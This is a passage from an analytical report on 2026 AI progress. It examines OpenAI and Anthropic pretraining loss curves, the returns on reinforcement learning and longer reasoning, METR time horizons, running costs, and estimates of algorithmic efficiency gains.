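Here $\ell$ is the loss, $t$ is time in years, $a$ sets the starting height, and $\tau$ is the breakpoint, which falls in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the later rate would lower the loss by 0.117, more than the 0.066 from three years at the earlier rate.

The general finding is more secure than the exact ratio. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit, so about a dozen points determine four numbers: the height, the two slopes and the breakpoint. The steep line depends on less than a year of releases. The first slope is also close to zero, so small changes to it change the ratio a lot. A slope of 0.03 would make the speed-up about fivefold, and 0.015 would make it about tenfold. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on the fitting method, according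 to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

Loss also fell unevenly before 2026. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most a little over a year, and then barely changed until GPT-5.3, except in GPT-4.5. The average of 0.022 a year combines that quick drop with the long pause after it. Over the whole record, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year. The pace in 2026 was about three times that, which is still fast but much less extraordinary than seven times the pre-2026 average.

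### What could explain the acceleration?

One explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, as the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems, then applied two years of ordinary research by humans, and then used the chips it had accumulated for a few quick increases in scale. The timing fits, because outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

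Epoch AI had noted the conditions for such a catch-up in September 2025. Training runs had grown slowly since GPT-4 while companies kept building data centres, so the available compute was growing faster than the runs. If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI's training runs catching up with the available compute, and it should flatten once they have caught up.

Some of the bend might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. One possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and part of the flat stretch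 is an illusion. The tokenizer change could not explain the steep fall two years later, though.

Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on a sample of code even if they got no better at predicting other text. Ivanov offers some evidence against this worry in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Across 19 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated. The sample included none of OpenAI's closed models, however, and only OpenAI could run the same check on them.

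### Anthropic's record

A second company's record can help show whether the recovery was specific to OpenAI or industry-wide. Anthropic published one on 4 December 2026, in a reply to Pachocki by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) goes back to Claude 1. Anthropic used its own text and units, so the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, but not their heights.

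According to figures from 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It stayed at 0.279 for the next two Sonnet models, until February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.225.

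Anthropic's pause was much shorter than OpenAI's, and its acceleration is milder. How strong the acceleration looks depends on which models we count. The loss fell by 5% from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, but by 10% from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. Including the unreleased model makes the end of the curve steeper because it enters the chart earlier than it would have as a product. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

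This is roughly what gw's explanation predicts, since the company with less catching up to do sped up less. But the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't fully account for Anthropic's milder acceleration.

### When loss and ability part

Kaplan published the curve partly to show how much it leaves out. Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

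| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparisons between models from the same company are therefore more reliable than comparisons across the two companies.

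From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rose by more than ten points. In both cases the improvement came after pretraining, so this measure does not capture it. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

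The table gives some evidence that lower loss still brings more ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging pretraining, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored ten points higher. However, this is only one pair, and GPT-4.5 may also have had better post-training.

Ivanov tested the relationship across more models, using the 19 open-weight reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The method was to predict each model's capability score from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

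$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{loss} + b_2 \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $b_2$ measures how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress happened without any improvement in loss, and roughly half accompanied better pretraining. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same split holds for closed models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

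The timing is harder to explain, because loss and measured capability sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. OpenAI's loss was flat then. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration.

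Companies did not all speed up at the same time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's scores did not start rising about twice as fast until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning caused both accelerations but took effect later at Anthropic. This would explain the difference in timing, but not why OpenAI's much better base models in 2026 did not make the index rise faster.

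Three METR researchers proposed an answer on 5 December. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model is no better. The balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. If most of the gains came from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more came from better base models in 2026, a combined score could rise steadily throughout. Tests that allow only very short answers should then show a break in 2026. The idea remains a hypothesis, and METR published it in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

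### Is there a wall?

Pretraining has not hit a wall, if a wall means that loss stops falling. OpenAI's pretraining loss is now far below where it stood from 2023 to 2025. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's loss chart as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

The stricter test of diminishing returns is whether loss is higher than a scaling law predicts, but neither company has published the data needed to apply it, including each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training operations instead of dates on the horizontal axis. With dates, the chart would look the same whether a model's loss matched the prediction or was well above it.

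Even if more pretraining stopped improving models, that would refute only the strictest version of the scaling claim, which is that scaling pretraining alone is enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

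Falling loss is also weaker support for the scaling claim than it looks, because compute is only one of the things that changed between models. Better algorithms and better data lower the loss too. In terms of the previous section's formula,

$$L - E \propto (gC)^{-\kappa}$$

where $C$ is compute and $g$ is the gain in efficiency from better methods. Loss depends on the product of the two, the effective compute. A company that uses ten times the compute with the same methods gets the same loss as one that makes its methods ten times as efficient with the same compute. A chart of loss against time can show that the product grew, but it cannot show which part grew.

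The same applies to the years when loss stayed flat. Flat loss is evidence that more compute doesn't help only if compute was rising, and most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress. We know only an upper limit on compute, not how much it grew from one model to the next, so we cannot calculate how much of the fall in loss came from added compute. To measure this directly, a developer would have to train models with the same data and methods but different amounts of compute, and compare their loss on the same text.

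## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, and at what cost?

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on a capability index while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible. Both take compute, so developers can scale both, but a developer pays for the training once and for the reasoning every time somebody asks a question.

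### Learning from answers a program can check

For reinforcement learning, a program can score an attempt at a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and an attempt at a programming task by running the code against a set of tests. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe the common way of learning from these scores. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average:

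$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

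If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, but the developer still pays for the attempts. Only problems the model solves some of the time are useful, so developers need harder ones as it improves.

The score depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy. If checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach leads to more right answers, training makes those habits more common. This is how a model learns to use a long chain of thought. A model without this training can also produce thousands of extra tokens, but they improve its answers much less.

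The drawback of reinforcement learning is that each attempt yields little information. Pretraining tests the model's prediction of every token, whereas a reinforcement learning attempt thousands of tokens long may be marked only right or wrong. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

### What OpenAI's o1 charts imply

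In October 2025 Ord used OpenAI's charts to work out how much each kind of scaling improves performance. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both were logarithmic and covered roughly a hundredfold range.

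On the answering graph, 100 times the compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On the training graph, 100 times the compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, or 15 points per tenfold increase. The compute needed to go from 20% to 80% is then

$$10^{60/30} = 100\times \text{ for answering}, \qquad 10^{60/15} = 10{,}000\times \text{ for training.}$$

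Using exactly 33% and 66% would give a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000. But a later OpenAI graph, covering training from o1 through o3, showed a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. That averages 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, close to Ord's figure.

Because the slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the slope for answering compute, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. If multiplying reinforcement learning compute by $R$ has the same effect as multiplying answering compute by $I$, then $R = I^2$. For pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that multiplying pretraining compute by 100 has about the same effect as multiplying answering compute by 1,000. If $P$ is the equivalent factor for pretraining, then $I = P^{1.5}$, and therefore $R = P^3$.

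| Reinforcement learning | Answering | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| 10,000× | 100× | 22× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 100× |

Each row lists increases that should have about the same effect. The last row corresponds to the step from one early whole-numbered GPT model to the next, so making that step through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase.

These returns are poor, but reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it started so small. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds 10%, and the total cost rises by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had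 already spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for that model. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over, with perhaps one more tenfold increase to come.

Longer reasoning would then have to supply most of the progress from compute. Ord found that it already supplied most of the improvement when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat even when answers stayed the same length, but chains of thought about 30 times as long produced the larger gain. Training cost perhaps 1% more, while each answer cost up to 30 times as much.

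The millionfold figure is sensitive to error because it multiplies several rough estimates. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as answering, instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 30,000. The slopes also come from one company's methods and from percentage scores on competition mathematics. Ord found the expected pattern in GPT-5 as well, since o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match it on two other benchmarks. But this confirms the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

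Ord's broader worry was that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into more intelligence, rather than just more time to think. Tests without written reasoning give some evidence against this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks and required answers without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. Models are still improving when thinking is held to a fixed minimum. But better pretraining may explain much of this improvement, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

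### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

Published experiments can test the returns more directly than a chart without numbers. The largest, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. The model attempted each problem 16 times, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

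Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems the model solved:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

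The team combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, had used the same number of hours on older chips, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted performance over the second 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.61, so even endless training would leave the model failing about 39% of attempts at problems of this kind. The margin of error, based on three repeated runs, was 0.02.

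In shorter runs, $B$ was about 2 for this recipe. At that value, a model achieves 10% of its possible gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 99% at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a roughly ninefold increase in compute, and further training adds little.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so it is not necessarily worse for scaling than Ord's straight line. In the early experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer chains of thought also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Frontier developers can change all of these between models, so their progress can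 continue after any single run flattens.

The curve may not flatten where the formula predicts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same amount to the score. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, where an S-shape and a straight line look alike, and only very long runs can reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried both formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted the observed training well. But the two formulas predict different results at much larger scale, and the scaling claim depends on those results.

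Pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99 that strengthened as reinforcement learning increased. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows as a power law with the reinforcement learning compute budget, so a developer with more compute should train a bigger model as well as training for longer. These results also complicate Ord's exchange rate, because if a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive, there is no fixed rate at which one can replace the other.

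*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends asking whether a change raises the limit of what a model can do or only helps the model reach that limit sooner. According to the *Primer*, better training problems and more reliable answer checking can raise the limit, while most changes to how attempts are sampled only save compute. A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

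### METR's time horizon

Curves fitted to mathematics problems don't show how much useful work a model can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

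$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is shorter at higher reliability. If $h$ were 16 hours and $\beta$ were 1, the 80% horizon would be four hours.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

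Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks that models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold in a year.

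The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The older set of tasks had become too easy for the best models. In January METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

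ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The chart is therefore more reliable for comparing rates of progress than for deciding which jobs AI can do today.

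Equal multiples on the chart also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Crossing that range accounts for some of the rapid early growth, but it cannot account for recent growth because the leading models passed it long ago.

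### What long runs cost

METR's chart measures tasks in human hours and leaves out the cost of the AI's work. METR limits the tokens and time for each run but checks that the token limit didn't reduce the model's performance. The horizon therefore shows what a model can do with a generous token budget, but a company deciding whether to use the model also needs to know the price.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That total combines many easy and hard runs, so it can't show what a single run costs on a task at the limit of a model's time horizon.

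Failed attempts add to the cost there. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and a program can recognise a good result, a success costs, on average, twice as much as an attempt. But GPT-5's attempts at the same task were far from independent. It failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts at those would mostly have wasted money. If no program can check the result, a person must also spend time checking it.

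But the price of any fixed level of performance is falling fast. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and another that puts the average at 13. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and more efficient algorithms alone to cut the underlying compute cost at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

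In a less extreme case, with invented figures, an AI system can do a thorough engineering analysis only by running many agents for a long time, at a cost of $1 million. The customer would pay $10,000, so the price has to fall a hundredfold before the customer will buy it.

| Yearly fall in price | Years until the analysis costs $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3 |
| 5× | 2.9 |
| 10× | 2.0 |
| 13× | 1.8 |

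Raising o1's score on AIME from 20% to 80% took a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer the questions. If prices fall tenfold a year, an answer that needs 100 times the usual compute today will cost as much in two years as an ordinary answer does now. High running costs are therefore more likely to delay the use of an ability than to prevent it. Even a short delay could matter for the claim that superintelligence would follow quickly, because the first AGI might be too expensive to run in large numbers.

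Falling prices don't make the newest abilities cheap. Suppose the cost of a run grows in proportion to the length of the task, the longest task AI can complete grows tenfold a year, and the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year. Next year's longest task will then cost as much as this year's does now, even though the price of this year's will have fallen by 90%. If costs grow faster than task length, running AI at the frontier will get more expensive even as existing abilities get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues also note that some users, such as those defending computers against attack, may always need the most capable models.

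### Work that no program can check

Most jobs include a lot of work that has no checkable answer, so AGI would require abilities that spread beyond mathematics and code. The evidence from METR on whether they do is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

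METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, but designing evaluations is close to the work an automated AI researcher would have to do.

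Time horizons estimated from AI companies' internal work also fall far short of the benchmark trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with horizons estimated from models' scores on a capability index. For 1 September 2026, the index-based estimate of the frontier horizon at 80% reliability was 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from internal work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, so the index-based estimate was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

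The 80% standard probably exaggerates the problem. OpenAI reported that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was far longer than 12 minutes. Some of the tasks researchers give an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% were impossible, a model would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a model that often succeeds at a three-hour task but can't be relied on for a 15-minute one still needs someone to check its work.

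Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction because it needs a score soon after each attempt. Whether the choice was good may not be clear for years, and experts may disagree even then. Developers could ask another model to grade the attempts, and Khatri and colleagues suggest studying how graders that use more compute affect scaling. But a model learns to produce whatever its grader rewards. If today's models judge philosophical arguments worse than people do, a model trained on their grades could learn to repeat their mistakes.

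## How much of the progress comes from scale, and how long can scale keep growing?

Developers were finding better methods while they were adding compute. If those methods produced most of the progress, scaling alone doesn't explain it. Researchers try to separate the two effects by measuring how much algorithms improve each year.

### Putting a number on better methods

The simplest approach is to choose an old result and measure how much less compute newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 1/44 of the training compute, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

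The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is about threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace it to a 2024 analysis of hundreds of past models by Anson Ho's team. Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.83 times a year, or 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. But larger models also tended to use newer methods, so a statistical fit can attribute gains from size to the methods. Gundlach and colleagues mention a proposed correction that might cut the total gain by about a factor of ten.

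Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's score $S$ depends on its training compute $F$ and on the quality of its methods, $b$:

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

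Here $k$ is how much extra compute raises the score. To find it, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share their data and methods. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Raising the score by the same amount through compute alone would have taken

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much compute, so methods became about six times as efficient each year.

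By these numbers, roughly 40% of the progress came from scale. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods accounted for 0.297 of that, or 54%. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, which would add $0.168 \times \ln 4$, or 0.23, and explain most of the rest.

But the even split is sensitive to $k$. If we use only the Llama 2 models, better methods supplied 47% of the improvement, and efficiency grew fourfold a year. With only the Llama 3.1 models, the figures are 73% and twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, their range for the yearly gain runs from none to fiftyfold.

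The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds that the least compute anyone had used to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced most of this result. Many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, almost any later model would look efficient by comparison.

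### Gains that appear only at scale

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues took a small, modern Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the team hadn't tested raised the total to only about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

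Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Developers also switched from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's, which added another factor of 3.7 for runs of that size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which totaled 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year.

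Scaling laws explain how an idea can become more valuable as training runs grow. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\kappa_{\text{old}}}$ with an old method and as $C^{-\kappa_{\text{new}}}$ with a new one. If the new method matches the old one with $1/f$ of the compute, then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\kappa_{\text{old}}/\kappa_{\text{new}}}$$

When the exponents are equal, $f$ is constant and the idea is worth the same at every scale. Gundlach's Transformers had an exponent of 0.093. If an older design had an exponent of 0.070 (a figure invented for the example), $f$ would grow roughly as the fourth root of compute, so the idea would be about ten times as valuable in a run 10,000 times as large.

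The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond any model the team trained. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. But few people have tried to scale up the LSTM, and better settings for it might narrow that gap.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the credit for progress can't be cleanly divided between scale and ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at $10^{20}$ operations and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. The fourfold gain would depend on having both the design and the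 extra compute.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Anyone using an old enough baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody found a better method.

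Davidson thinks AI companies mostly avoid this distortion, because they probably compare each new model with methods only months or a year old. In another invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the newer model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company used its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the 2025 methods might need only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between 2.5 and 3.3 is the part of the gain that required a larger run.

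Ideas that help only at scale are also hard to discover on a small budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on Gundlach's work, gives this as one reason nobody corrected Kaplan's advice until 2022. The mistake made little difference until training runs were very large.

Some of the progress came from better data rather than better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Together, these multiply to a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which fits with Gundlach's finding of slower progress at small scale.

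Patel and Han don't conclude that design work mattered little. Much of it went into keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models and clusters grew. This made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that a measure of compute saved doesn't capture. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

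### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Kaplan, who credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent gains, said that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many with far fewer. That threshold is roughly 300 times what GPT-3 used six years earlier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

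Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, but Nesov expects that run to use about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which would mean Anthropic has not stopped scaling.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in any one run. His reason, according to 机器之心, is that AI research keeps getting more productive. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it.

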